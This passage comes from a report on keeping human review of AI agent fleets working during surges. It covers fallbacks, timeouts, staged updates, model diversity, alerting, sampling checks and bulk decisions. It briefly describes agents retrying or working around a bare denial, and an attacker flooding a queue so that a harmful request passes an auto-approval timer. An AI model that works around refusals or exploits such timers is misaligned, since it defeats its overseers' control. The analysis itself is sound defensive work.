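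AI makes this problem worse by producing new footage on demand. During the war with Iran that began in February 2026, one fake video of missiles striking Tel Aviv appeared in more than 300 posts, according to BBC Verify figures in TechBriefly (2026). Software can match those posts to one another, but each new fake needs a judgment about whether the event it shows happened.

Transparency reports show surges in little detail. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) says that violent and graphic content on Facebook rose by about a third, from 0.15–0.16% of views in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, "due to real world events". A quarterly average can hide a day when the queue was many times its normal length.

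Large platforms now rely much more on automation in ordinary times. In 2019, removing videos without human review was an emergency measure for YouTube. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok removed about 112 million items in the European Union in the second half of 2025, and software handled 93.8% of the violating content without prior human review. TikTok says that 97.6% of the automated decisions were accurate. If the rest were mistakes, it wrongly removed about 2.5 million items, or nearly 14,000 a day.

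Appeals don't correct all of these mistakes. Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* describes how TikTok's software penalized one of the fact-checking charity's own videos and TikTok rejected its appeal. The article also mentions reports that TikTok has cut hundreds of British trust and safety jobs and closed whole moderation teams elsewhere. Press reports in OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026) suggest that Meta's plans could replace most of its human reviewers.

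Automation lets a platform absorb a larger surge of familiar content, and Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) lists faster responses to real-world events among its aims. But fewer reviewers remain to handle unfamiliar content. Brookings points out that a company can reassign its own moderators to a surge, while the volunteers who write crowdsourced corrections are harder to direct in a crisis.

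A fault in the moderation software can also cause many errors at once. At the end of 2025, a single bug briefly more than doubled the number of items that Meta removed by mistake, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). A company that relies on appeals to correct its software's mistakes could then face a surge of appeals when the software is least able to help.

### How far the comparison with agents goes

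An agent operator can also use one decision to settle many requests with the same cause, but matching requests is harder than matching videos. A copy of a video contains nearly everything a reviewer needs to judge it, at least under a rule without exceptions, but two agents can send identical error messages and need opposite answers. Suppose 300 agents lose their connection while paying invoices. 270 of them lost it before the payment went out, while the other 30 had paid and lost only the confirmation. If the operator told all 300 to try again, those 30 would pay their invoices twice.

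Platforms can also err more safely during a surge by removing too much. YouTube could restore a wrongly removed video later, although a news report might have lost most of its audience by then. An agent operator can't recover a deleted database or a payment that has left the country. Stopping the agent is often easier to undo, but a robotaxi that stops in front of an ambulance does harm for as long as it stays there.

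Appeals may be the hardest part of content moderation to copy. An uploader notices when a video disappears and has a reason to complain. If a reviewer wrongly approves an agent's action, the agent has no reason to object, and a customer who loses money may not find out for weeks. An operator that lets software decide during a surge and postpones human review would have to choose for itself which decisions to recheck, including a random sample of those nobody has questioned.

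## What agents do while no one answers

A fallback is what an agent does when no reviewer answers in time. The example fleet hardly needs one on an ordinary day, because the mean wait is 16 seconds. But if a shared fault makes 200 of the 1,000 agents ask for help at once, the 14 reviewers can answer only about 23 of them in the first 10 minutes. The harm from the fault then depends largely on what the other 177 agents do.

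### Six possible fallbacks

| Fallback | Safe if | Software example | Driving example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wait | Nothing gets worse during the wait | An agent keeps a draft report until someone answers | A car stays in a parking space |
| Stop safely | The agent can reach a safe state without help | An agent saves a shared file, unlocks it and ends the task | A car pulls over to the curb |
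| Undo the last step | The step is reversible and nobody has relied on it yet | An agent restores the previous price list | A car backs out of a blocked driveway when the road behind is clear |
| Continue with harmless work | The work doesn't depend on the answer | An agent compares delivery costs while its question waits | A car drives on along an open road while it waits for advice about a closure ahead |
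| Refuse after a time limit | Not acting does little harm | An agent drops an optional purchase | A car cancels a pickup that it can't reach |
| Proceed after a time limit | A mistake would be cheap and reversible | A coding agent starts work on a separate copy of the code | A car takes the default of two open routes |

*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) catalogs design decisions in the software that runs an agent. Joshi could observe how five existing tools handle unanswered approval requests, and four of them wait indefinitely. This count is only a rough guide, because it comes from Joshi's notes and the tools' versions were not recorded. Waiting works when a developer will be back soon. For unattended work, Joshi recommends refusing requests immediately, because no one will ever answer them. In a flood of requests, reviewers are on duty but won't get to most requests in time,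 so an agent should consider the expected wait, not just whether a reviewer is on duty.

Several designs rule out approval by default. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), an action that nobody approves in time either ends or stays on hold. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) requires every held action to have a deadline and a chosen outcome if the deadline passes. The system can refuse the action, pass it to someone with more authority, or record it as unresolved, but it can't carry out the action. Passing requests on helps little if 177 of them reach the same manager at once.

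A refusal also has to tell the agent accurately what happened. Joshi warns that a bare "denied" invites an agent to retry or look for a way around. In the coding tool Cursor, a request to switch modes expires after 15 seconds, according to a forum thread, *Don't skip plan mode if I don't respond fast enough*. If the user is in another window, Cursor wrongly tells the agent that the user rejected the switch, and the agent may abandon a good plan. It would be better to tell the agent that nobody was available and that the action did not happen.

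Late approvals create another risk. The system in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves an agent's state when it asks for approval, lets it do other tasks, and resumes from the same point once the approval arrives. That works well after a few minutes, but after five hours a price or an account balance may have changed. *Faramesh* (2026) instead treats the approval as new information and checks the action again before it runs. A similar rule in *Testing Agentic Service Systems* blocks an action if someone withdrew permission for it during the wait, even if the reviewer approved it. Checking again is safer after a long backlog, although actions that fail the second check may come back as new escalations.

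### Approval by timeout

Google's coding agent Jules shows the user a plan before it writes any code. If the user navigates away, the plan is eventually approved automatically when a timer runs out, according to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*. This is reasonable if someone checks the code before using it. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026) reports that a second agent now critiques plans that no person has to approve, and that this cut task failures by 9.5%. The critic may help less in a common-mode failure, because a critic built on the same model could share the fault.

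A timer is much more dangerous when actions are hard to reverse. Suppose the example fleet automatically approved any action that had waited 10 minutes. On ordinary days only about 0.02% of requests wait that long, or one every two days, so the timer would seem harmless. When 200 agents ask at once, it would approve about 177 actions that nobody had read, as many as it would normally approve in 11 months. The fault behind the requests may also have made those actions wrong. The backlog would disappear within minutes, so the operator's records would misleadingly show a quick recovery.

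An attacker could exploit the same timer by queuing harmless requests ahead of a harmful one. If all 14 reviewers were busy, about two dozen harmless requests would delay the harmful one past the 10-minute limit.

Proceeding without permission can be worse on the road, where a mistake can rarely be undone. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles in November 2026, partly because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. The failure may not have involved a timer, but a car that drove on after a fixed wait would create the same danger.

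### Which requests can wait five hours?

In a flood, how long each request will wait matters more than the mean wait that Besanson's test uses, and it depends on the order in which reviewers answer requests. If the 14 reviewers take the 200 extra requests first, the last agent waits about 86 minutes. If they keep answering ordinary requests first, they can answer only 40 of the extra requests an hour, and the last agent waits five hours.

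| Time after the fault | Of the 200, answered if they go first | Of the 200, answered if ordinary requests go first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 minutes | 23 | 7 |
| 1 hour | 140 | 40 |
| 2 hours | 200 | 80 |
| 5 hours | 200 | 200 |

Suppose the 200 agents were doing four kinds of work:

- 130 were preparing reports or code changes for the next day. These can wait five hours.
- 40 were placing orders with a supplier that closes in two hours. These can't wait five hours, but they can wait behind ordinary requests.
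- 20 had stopped halfway through updating customer records. These shouldn't wait at all, because other agents may read the inconsistent records. The software should undo each update before it asks for help.
- 10 had found suspicious payments that would leave the bank in 10 minutes. These have to go ahead of everything else.

If reviewers take the payments first, then ordinary requests, then the supplier orders, they finish the orders after about 75 minutes and meet every deadline without extra staff. With 40 suspicious payments instead of 10, they would reach only 23 in time. The operator would have to decide beforehand what happens to the other 17. Holding a payment is usually easier to reverse than sending it.

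Reviewers can handle requests in this order only if each request arrives with its deadline. Otherwise, sorting the 200 requests at 20 seconds each would take one reviewer more than an hour.

### When hundreds of agents take the same precaution

A fallback that is safe for one agent can be unsafe for hundreds. Suppose a district has 100 one-way streets with two lanes each, and a stopped car blocks one lane. One stopped car doesn't close a street, because traffic can pass in the other lane. If cars stop in random lanes, 20 of them close about one street on average, 40 close about three, and 80 close about 11. Each doubling of stopped cars more than triples the number of closed streets. Real cars would probably close more streets than this, because they gather on busy roads.

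Paused agents can block healthy ones in a similar way. Suppose the 1,000 agents share 250 database connections. Each agent holds a connection while it waits for a reviewer and otherwise needs one 10% of the time. On an ordinary day, ten waiting agents hold ten connections and the others use about 99. After the fault, 210 waiting agents hold 210, which leaves 40 for the 790 healthy agents that need about 79. Healthy agents then stall too. This would not happen if each agent released its connection before asking for help.

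One group's precaution can trigger another's, as happened with data centers in Virginia. On July 22, 2026, a power line failed in Ashburn, and data centers in the region switched to backup power to protect themselves. According to PJM, the regional grid operator, the sudden loss of their demand disturbed the voltage, which caused a second group using 1,099 megawatts to switch too. About 3,800 megawatts of demand left the grid without warning, nearly 4% of the total. Power Magazine describes this as thousands of small successes happening at once. PJM brought the grid back within its limits in nine minutes.

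A similar event in 2024 removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand. The American Public Power Association reports that the data centers' own protection, not the utility's equipment, disconnected them. NERC, which oversees grid reliability in North America, found in its *Incident Review* that frequency and voltage rose as a result. Bauer (2025) notes in *Data Center Load Loss* that the demand did not return immediately and that data center equipment locks itself out after several disturbances in a short time. An operator of agents therefore also needs a plan for ending the fallback. People have to restart any agents that stay locked out, and agents that all restart together can cause a second surge.

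AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* describes how Amazon learned a similar lesson around 2001. The company's web servers got shipping times from local caches and queried the main database directly if a cache failed. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at about the same time. The servers' queries then locked up the database, which took down the whole website and stopped Amazon's warehouses worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would only have been unable to see shipping times.

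AWS now almost never uses fallbacks, partly because code that rarely runs can hide faults for years. It prefers to make the main system more reliable or to let the caller handle the error. An agent fleet can't fully follow this advice, because the caller is often a person who is already too busy to answer. But it can do what AWS recommends when a fallback is essential, which is to use it as often as possible in normal operation. Even then, daily use by one agent doesn't show that the fallback will work when 200 agents use it at once.

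### Thirty minutes without operators

Nuclear engineers design automatic protection to keep a plant safe for a set period without operators. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets this period at about 30 minutes, counted from when the control room gets a signal that a safety system is needed. European regulators count from slightly earlier, when the event itself occurs. Guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency suggests 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant.

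ONR's half-hour rule rests on the premise that people make the most errors just after an event begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation. ONR did not get the figure by measuring how long operators need. The rule requires designers to install automatic systems large enough to give operators time. Operators may still step in early, for example to start a system that has failed, but they must not be able to switch off one that is working correctly. ONR accepts shorter times for simple tasks, such as a crane driver stopping a crane.

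*Item B-17*, by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), gives rough error rates for the same idea. It assumes that trained operators fail once in 100 actions in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later, while automatic controls fail once in 10,000. At those rates, reviewers who rushed through 200 decisions would make about two errors, and calmer reviewers would probably make none. The NRC chose these figures to set priorities and did not base them on measurements. It called the uncertainties very large. In 2000 it closed the issue without new requirements because it judged that better training and emergency procedures had resolved the concern. The American approach leaves more room for case-by-case analysis. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) explains how to calculate and validate the time for each action.

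The process industries also limit how far safety may depend on a person answering an alarm:

- HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* treats an alarm that is supposed to cut risk more than tenfold as a full safety system, with stricter requirements.
- The Petro Solutions' *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer* gives 10 to 15 minutes as a typical minimum for a control-room response, and warns that an alarm may not count as protection if the operator is busy with other critical work.
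- After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, the investigating board called for independent, automatic overflow prevention in *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites*. Process Engineering's *Lessons from Buncefield* explains that the aim was to stop sites relying on an operator to answer an alarm.

*Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reported that some companies gave such alarms no credit for reducing risk, while others assumed they cut it by a factor of 100.

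A staffing method from HSE (2001) is the easiest of these to apply to agents. It compares how long an operator may be away from the control room with how quickly a problem could become unrecoverable. If the absence could be longer, the plant fails the assessment unless it has another reliable way to detect the problem. For an agent at the back of an 86-minute queue, the reviewer is in effect absent for 86 minutes.

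Thirty minutes would be too short for the example fleet. The nuclear rule gives one crew time to understand one plant, but the example fleet's 14 reviewers must answer 200 agents. If they spent half an hour finding the cause and then took the requests in order, the last agent would wait almost two hours. An operator should calculate its own period by adding the time it takes to diagnose a fault to the time it takes to work through the queue.

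Some agents can't wait safely for an answer everywhere they might stop, so the operator has to act before they get stuck. Waymo reduced the number of cars on the road before a storm in the Bay Area on November 18, 2026, and paused service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. One car still blocked a flooded intersection.

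### Ask, search or keep working

The October 2026 model by Wang and colleagues also gives a rule for when a waiting agent should keep searching for the answer itself. In each short period, the shared person is available with probability a and answers at most one question. An agent that has asked its question and has no other work should search again while the person is away if

q(η + w/a) > c

Here q is the chance that the next search succeeds, η is the cost of the person's time to answer, w is the cost of one period's delay, and c is the cost of a search. The average wait for the person is 1/a periods, so searching is more worthwhile when people are scarce. Each failed search lowers q, because the information is then less likely to be in the records. In one of the paper's examples, a is 0.5 and the agent gives up after five failed searches. If the person were available only a tenth as often,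 the agent would give up after eight under the same formula.

With several agents, a question also delays everyone else who needs the person. Wang and colleagues estimate this effect by calculating exactly how much the two tasks in each pair would delay each other, then adding up the results. If two agents can only wait for an answer, the extra penalty is the smaller of their two delay penalties, divided by *a*. On small synthetic problems, the resulting policy's penalty was 18% to 31% lower on average than those of three simple rules, such as always asking. Compared with a version that ignored the other agents' need for the person, its penalty was about 2% lower with four tasks and 12% lower with 48.

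They also tested the policy with language model agents that chose suppliers. When searching was expensive and the person was rarely available, the policy saved 11% compared with the version that ignored other agents, but it saved nothing when the person was always available. The 11% comes from only ten groups of tasks with widely varying results, though it is close to the 9% the model predicts.

A shared fault violates two of the model's assumptions. The first is that agents' searches are independent. If the records system is down, every search fails, but each agent learns only from its own failures. With the five-search limit, 200 agents could make 1,000 useless searches, although the first few dozen failures would have shown that something was wrong. The second assumption is that the person's availability in one period doesn't depend on the period before. When requests flood in, reviewers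 who are busy now will almost certainly still be busy in the next period. Wang and colleagues name availability that carries over between periods as a subject for future work.

One of their results does apply to a flood. When no search can succeed, their policy costs at most twice the minimum. For this to help, the operator's software would have to detect that searching had become useless and notify all the agents.

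### Fallbacks that need a connection

Many robotaxi companies program a car that can't reach remote staff in time to enter a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping at the roadside. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, points out that this assumes the car can get there without guidance. That assumption is weakest when the car asked for help because it couldn't find a way forward. If the connection then fails, as it apparently did in Wuhan, the car can neither get help nor reach the minimal risk condition.

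Software agents often need connections to stop safely, and those connections may fail too. If an agent's model runs on a provider's servers, an outage there leaves the agent unable to work out how to stop safely, so ordinary code on the operator's own machines has to do it. Undoing a database update requires a connection to that database. A timer on a central server can't notify a disconnected agent that its request has expired, so the timer should run next to the agent.

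AWS sends login credentials to its customers' servers in advance and keeps them valid for many hours. If the system that distributes them fails, the servers keep using the credentials they have. An operator could likewise store fallback instructions with each agent, or a map of safe stopping places in each self-driving car. But a disconnected agent would keep following old instructions after the operator had changed them. Stored instructions should therefore let an agent save its work, release shared resources and stop, but not start anything new.

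## Containing a shared fault and settling it with fewer decisions

Even with good fallbacks, 200 stopped agents leave the reviewers with 20 hours of work. An operator can reduce that work by keeping a fault from reaching most of the fleet, and by settling many requests with one decision when a fault does spread.

### Releasing changes in stages

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update for its attack-detection software on Windows. The update was available for only 78 minutes, from 04:09 to 05:27 UTC, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, as TechTarget's *BitLocker workaround may offer aid for CrowdStrike customers* reports. The outage grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and government agencies.

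CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crashes to a mismatch between the update's template, which had 21 fields, and the software on each computer, which supplied only 20 values. The mismatch caused no crashes while the 21st field accepted any value, as it did in CrowdStrike's tests and in the first several updates that used the template. The July 19 update was the first to check that field for a specific value, so the software tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic checker had passed the update because it was designed on the assumption that the software would supply 21 values.

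CrowdStrike already released new versions of the software itself in stages, first on its own computers and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty update was a different kind of file, meant for quick responses to new attacks, and it skipped those stages. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of the affected computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed. The company would have noticed soon, because a computer crashed almost as soon as it used the file.

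Withdrawing the update protected computers that came online later but did not repair those that had crashed. According to McKinsey's *What should you be asking your team after the CrowdStrike outage?*, staff restarted a computer repeatedly and, if that failed, started it in safe mode and deleted the faulty file, which was harder on encrypted drives. They had to do this on each computer unless they could automate it, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage*. At 15 minutes each, 8.5 million repairs would take about 2.1 million hours. ITPro's *Millions of devices bricked and $5.4 billion in losses* reports that more than 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online by July 24.

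CrowdStrike now sends such updates to a small trial group and then to successively larger ones. After each step it waits and collects data, and it withdraws the update if problems appear. An operator of agents can do the same. If the example fleet's operator updates 20 of the 1,000 agents and the update stops all 20, the 14 reviewers clear the extra requests in half an hour, compared with 25 hours if the operator updates the whole fleet at once.

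How long to wait between stages depends on the fault. A fault that stops every agent shows up within minutes, but one that doubles how often agents ask for help is much harder to see. With such a fault, 20 agents would send about four requests an hour instead of two, and they often send four by chance. Over a full day they would send about 96 requests instead of 48, which is a clear difference.

Testing before release doesn't replace these stages. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had AI agents write the missile-interceptor program from Knight and Leveson's experiment. The 48 programs that passed 200 random tests later failed an average of 387 cases in a million. A program with that failure rate has about a 93% chance of passing 200 random tests.

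Staging is risky when the update fixes a security flaw, because attackers can use the flaw until the fix arrives. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, November 2026) describes organizations racing to patch flaws that AI tools had found, and says this rush can cause new glitches. Forlini (2026), in *'A failure of implementation'*, reports that some of these patches caused system failures. An operator in a hurry can shorten the stages without skipping them. Running the update on 20 agents for half an hour would expose a fault like CrowdStrike's and delay the patch for the other 980 by only that half hour.

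### Running more than one model

An operator can stage its own updates but not its model provider's changes. But it can run half of its agents on another provider's model, so that a fault in one model affects only half of them.

Suppose that four times a year, a fault in a model stops 20% of the agents that use it. The table compares a fleet on one model with a fleet split equally between two. The last column assumes that a quarter of each model's faults hit both models at once.

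| | One model | Two models, separate faults | Two models, some shared faults |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surges a year | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Largest surge | 200 requests | 100 requests | 200 requests |
| Time with a backlog, per year | 20 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Total time that requests wait, per year | 2,000 hours | 1,000 hours | 1,250 hours |

Splitting the fleet between two models halves the total waiting time if their faults are separate, since each request waits behind fewer others. If a share s of each model's faults hits both, the total waiting time is (1 + s)/2 times what it was with one model. The reviewers' work stays the same either way, because the agents still send 800 extra requests a year.

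Shared faults matter more to an operator that plans for its worst day. In the last column, the largest surge comes less often but is just as big, so the operator needs as many reserve reviewers as before.

For outages, s may be low because different providers run separate servers, but it is probably higher for mistakes because models often make the same ones. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) examined solutions to 224 programming problems from twelve models. A majority vote among five solutions raised average reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if failures were independent. When all the solutions came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30% of the expected gain. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or the prompt.

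Ron and colleagues found that two or more of their 48 programs failed on the same case 429 times, compared with 115 expected by chance. Even so, a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. The two halves of a split fleet usually follow the same instructions from their operator, so an unclear instruction can stop all the agents, whichever models they use.

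Choosing a second model from a different company is not a reliable way to avoid shared errors. In tests of agents in financial markets, *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that the errors of two highly capable models from different companies were more correlated than those of two weak models from the same company. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends measuring the correlation directly and repeating the measurement whenever a provider updates a model.

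Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, offer a way, without an answer key, to estimate whether two models are likely to fail together. Their software compresses the models' answers to the same prompt, both together and separately. If the answers compress much better together, the models write in similar ways, and such models also tend to share wrong answers. When groups of five models answered by majority vote, those the method picked as diverse gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The gain is modest, but the method is cheap enough for an operator to use before signing with a second provider.

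### Noticing a surge and finding its cause

A split fleet also makes a fault easier to diagnose. If requests jump only among agents on one model, that model is the likely cause. The operator needs an automatic alert to catch the jump early, since 14 busy reviewers may each see only one or two of the related requests.

The simplest alert counts requests in each six-minute interval and goes off when the count reaches a threshold. The example fleet averages 10 requests per interval. If requests are independent, a threshold of 20 gives about five false alarms every six days, which is enough for people to learn to ignore the alert. A threshold of 23 gives one about every two weeks, and 25 gives about four a year. Raising the threshold also makes small faults harder to detect.

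Counting similar requests separately works much better. Suppose the operator's software sorts requests into 20 types, such as refused logins or missing records, and each type averages one request every 12 minutes. An alert that goes off when any type reaches six requests in an interval also gives a false alarm about every two weeks. If a fault adds eight refused logins per interval, this alert detects it in the first interval 85% of the time, while the alert on the total, with its threshold of 23, detects it only 14% of the time.

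These figures assume that the average never changes. If agents start most of their jobs at 9 am, the operator has to set a higher threshold for that hour or accept an alarm every morning.

An alert doesn't identify the cause, which may not be known yet. On December 4, 2026, OpenAI's *Elevated error rates in the Agents API* (2026) announced errors in the company's service for running agents, and 14 minutes later the company was still investigating. Meanwhile, an operator can look for what the stuck agents have in common. Suppose 40 agents are stuck and 38 of them run this morning's update, which only 20% of the fleet has. If the update were unrelated to the problem, only about eight of the 40 would be running it.

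The operator needs to compare the stuck agents with the rest of the fleet. If 38 of the 40 stuck agents used the same email service, that would mean little if 95% of the fleet used it too. Two features can also coincide, for example if the operator sent the update first to agents that order from one supplier. To test whether the update is the cause, the operator could undo it on five stuck agents and see whether they recover.

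### Random checks for silent faults

No alert goes off if the agents don't notice that they are failing. The operator then has to check work that nobody has questioned. If a fault affects a share p of the agents, the chance that n random checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a fault affects 20% of the agents, 14 checks have about a 96% chance of finding at least one affected agent. Each check takes six minutes, so with one check per reviewer the total is 84 minutes of work. Reviewers can do the checks whenever the queue is empty, so they need not delay anyone.

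This assumes that reviewers recognize the fault when they see it. If they recognize it half the time, the probability falls to 77%. Anthropic's testers caught a dangerous command early in a session 17% of the time. If reviewers recognize the fault at that rate, the probability is only 38%. Like an AI monitor, a reviewer therefore needs independent evidence, such as the signed invoice.

Faults that affect few agents take many more checks to find. Fourteen checks would find a fault in 1% of agents only 13% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding it requires 299 checks, or about 30 hours of work. For a fault that rare, checking only the riskiest kinds of work may be more useful than sampling at random from all work.

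Reviewers will also find ordinary mistakes. If 2% of results are normally wrong, 14 checks will turn up at least one error about a quarter of the time, even with no shared fault. Waiting for two errors before raising the alarm cuts the false alarm rate to 3%, but it also lowers the chance of catching a fault that affects 20% of agents to roughly 80%. A better response to a single error is to check the same kind of work from another 14 agents.

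Checking daily also limits how much finished work people have to recheck. In the earlier example of a silent fault in 300 agents, finding it after a day instead of a week would cut the rechecking from 1,050 hours to 150.

### Making one decision for many requests

Once reviewers know what a group of requests has in common, they can make a bulk decision, which needs an action and a condition that determines which agents take it. In the earlier example of 300 agents that lost their connection while paying invoices, the action is to pay again, and the condition is that the bank has no record of the payment. The software can then settle 270 requests and exclude the 30 agents that had already paid. The condition has to use the bank's record because all 300 agents report the same error, whether or not their payment went through.

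If 200 agents in the example fleet stop and a bulk decision settles 180 of them after 20 minutes, the reviewers need about another half hour for the remaining 20. Answering all 200 separately would take 5 hours.

Reviewers then have to choose which of the remaining requests to answer first. Going by deadline works if they can meet every deadline. When they can't, they also have to consider the harm from missing each one. Suppose 40 requests each cost $100 if nobody answers within 10 minutes, and 60 each cost $5,000 if nobody answers within 20. The 14 reviewers can answer about 46 requests in 20 minutes. If they go by deadline, they answer 23 of each kind and prevent about $117,000 of losses, compared with $230,000 if they answer only the $5,000 requests.

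### Slowing or pausing the fleet

Reviewers recover faster if fewer new requests arrive, and an operator can reduce new requests by pausing healthy agents. But pausing loses more agent time than it saves. When a backlog of 200 requests clears in 5 hours, agents lose about 500 hours in total while they wait. If the operator pauses the 800 healthy agents, the backlog clears in 86 minutes, but the fleet loses nearly 1,300 hours.

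A pause makes sense for other reasons: the backlog may be producing new requests faster than reviewers can answer them, many waiting requests may have urgent deadlines, or, most importantly, agents that look healthy may be making the same mistake. If an hour of an agent's work is worth $5, pausing 1,000 agents for half an hour costs $2,500. If there is a 10% chance that they would otherwise do $100,000 of damage in that time, the pause prevents an expected loss of $10,000.

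If the evidence points to one update or one supplier, the operator can often pause only the agents that use it instead of the whole fleet. The operator should restart them in stages to avoid a second surge and to find out whether the repair worked.

### How air traffic control matches demand to people

Air traffic control has long limited demand to what people can handle. A controller can guide only so many aircraft at once, and an aircraft in flight can't stop and wait. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, therefore tries to hold flights on the ground before controllers have too many in the air.

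The FAA sets a trigger number for each sector of airspace, using a model of controllers' workload. According to the FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, staff adjust the number when a storm or broken equipment makes the sector harder to manage. Software compares the number with expected traffic, preferably 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead, and alerts staff if traffic will be too heavy. If the same sector triggers alerts day after day, staff must look for a lasting remedy, such as redrawing the sector. For an agent fleet, the equivalent would be a limit on expected requests that falls when reviewers go home or requests become harder.

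The FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management* describes two main ways to hold flights on the ground. In a ground delay program, each flight gets an arrival slot and waits at its departure airport until it can meet it. In a ground stop, every flight that meets a criterion, such as being bound for San Francisco, stays on the ground. Ground stops usually come with little or no warning, and staff must consider milder measures first. A common reason to order a ground stop is to gain time to set up a delay program, according to Fox Weather's *Airport ground stops vs. ground delays*. Nobody may release a flight without the approval of whoever ordered the stop. That rule would also suit a pause of an agent fleet, because it would prevent one team from restarting agents that another team has paused.

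The same approach works when staff are short. Suppose four of the 14 reviewers fall ill. The other ten can't keep up with the usual 100 requests an hour. To keep each reviewer's workload the same, the operator has to cut requests to about 71 an hour. It could do this by pausing 290 agents at random or, if 200 agents that handle payments send half of all requests, by pausing 116 of those.

Under FAA facility rules, a short-staffed air traffic control facility can report a staffing constraint and request limits on traffic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that the agency may slow or halt departures if there are too few controllers and no other facility can take over some of the work.

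During the federal government shutdown in November 2025, the FAA went further and ordered flight cuts at 40 airports, starting at 4% on November 7 and due to reach 10% a week later. Reports of short staffing peaked at 81 on November 8. As they declined, the Department of Transportation held the cuts at 6% (*Freeze Flight Reduction Plan at 6%*, 2025). Reports fell to three on November 14, and the FAA (2025) lowered the cuts to 3% from the next morning while it monitored whether the system could return to normal. An operator could bring back paused agents in the same gradual way.

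Air traffic control's practice of basing an alert on a single busy minute would work poorly for agents. *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014) explains that the FAA's software flagged a whole 15-minute interval if traffic in its busiest minute exceeded the alert threshold. The example fleet's reviewers can finish between two and three requests a minute. An alert that went off whenever four requests arrived in one minute would flag about 75% of ordinary 15-minute intervals.

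European flights normally get slots in the order they are planned to arrive in the congested area, which Ruiz, Kadour and Choroba (2019) call "first-plan-first-served". This is a simple way to be fair to competing airlines. An operator that runs all its agents for itself doesn't have to balance competing interests, so it can first help the agents whose delay would do the most harm. An operator that runs agents for several customers may need a fairness rule as well.

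Managing demand also shifts the effects of understaffing onto customers. Limited controller capacity and staffing caused 66% of Europe's flow-management delays in April 2026, according to EUROCONTROL (2026), which coordinates European air traffic. Similarly, an operator that has to pause agents every week probably needs more reviewers, even if its queue never gets long.

The largest difference between air traffic control and agent oversight is warning time. Controllers know about most flights hours in advance, but a shared software fault doesn't follow a schedule. Forecasts can help an operator prepare for the 9 am rush or a holiday shift, but a sudden fault calls for something closer to a ground stop.

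### When one decision is wrong for everyone

The main objection to bulk decisions is that one mistake affects every case. Suppose a reviewer's judgment is right 95% of the time. If reviewers decide 200 requests separately, they make 10 mistakes on average and have only about a 0.1% chance of making more than 20. One bulk decision for all 200 also averages 10 mistakes, but it has a 95% chance of causing none and a 5% chance of causing 200.

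Whether 200 mistakes with one cause are worse than 10 scattered ones depends on how harm adds up. Two hundred wrong payments can empty an account that could easily cover 10. But mistakes with a shared cause are much easier to notice, and one correction may fix them all.

The comparison is also biased toward separate decisions, because it assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. Fourteen people given the same briefing may all misread the same confusing error message. And it assumes that a bulk decision gets no more care than an ordinary one. Two hundred separate decisions take 20 hours, so an operator can spend an hour on the bulk decision and still save 19 hours.

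Having a second reviewer check the bulk decision is one good use of that hour. The table is based on the assumptions that the reviewers make mistakes independently, that the decision goes ahead only if both approve it, and that a trial on 10 agents always reveals a wrong decision.

| Method | Expected mistakes | Chance of more than 20 mistakes | Most mistakes possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 separate decisions | 10 | 0.1% | 200 |
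| One bulk decision | 10 | 5% | 200 |
| Bulk decision with two reviewers | 0.5 | 0.25% | 200 |
| Bulk decision after a trial on 10 agents | 0.5 | 0% | 10 |

If the two reviewers' mistakes have a correlation of 0.3, the chance that both are wrong rises from 0.25% to about 1.7%, which is still a third of the risk with one reviewer. To keep the correlation low, the second reviewer should see the evidence before learning what the first one decided. An AI system that resembles the agents is a weaker choice as second reviewer. When Kim and colleagues used language models as graders, the models marked a wrong answer as right whenever they had made the same mistake themselves.

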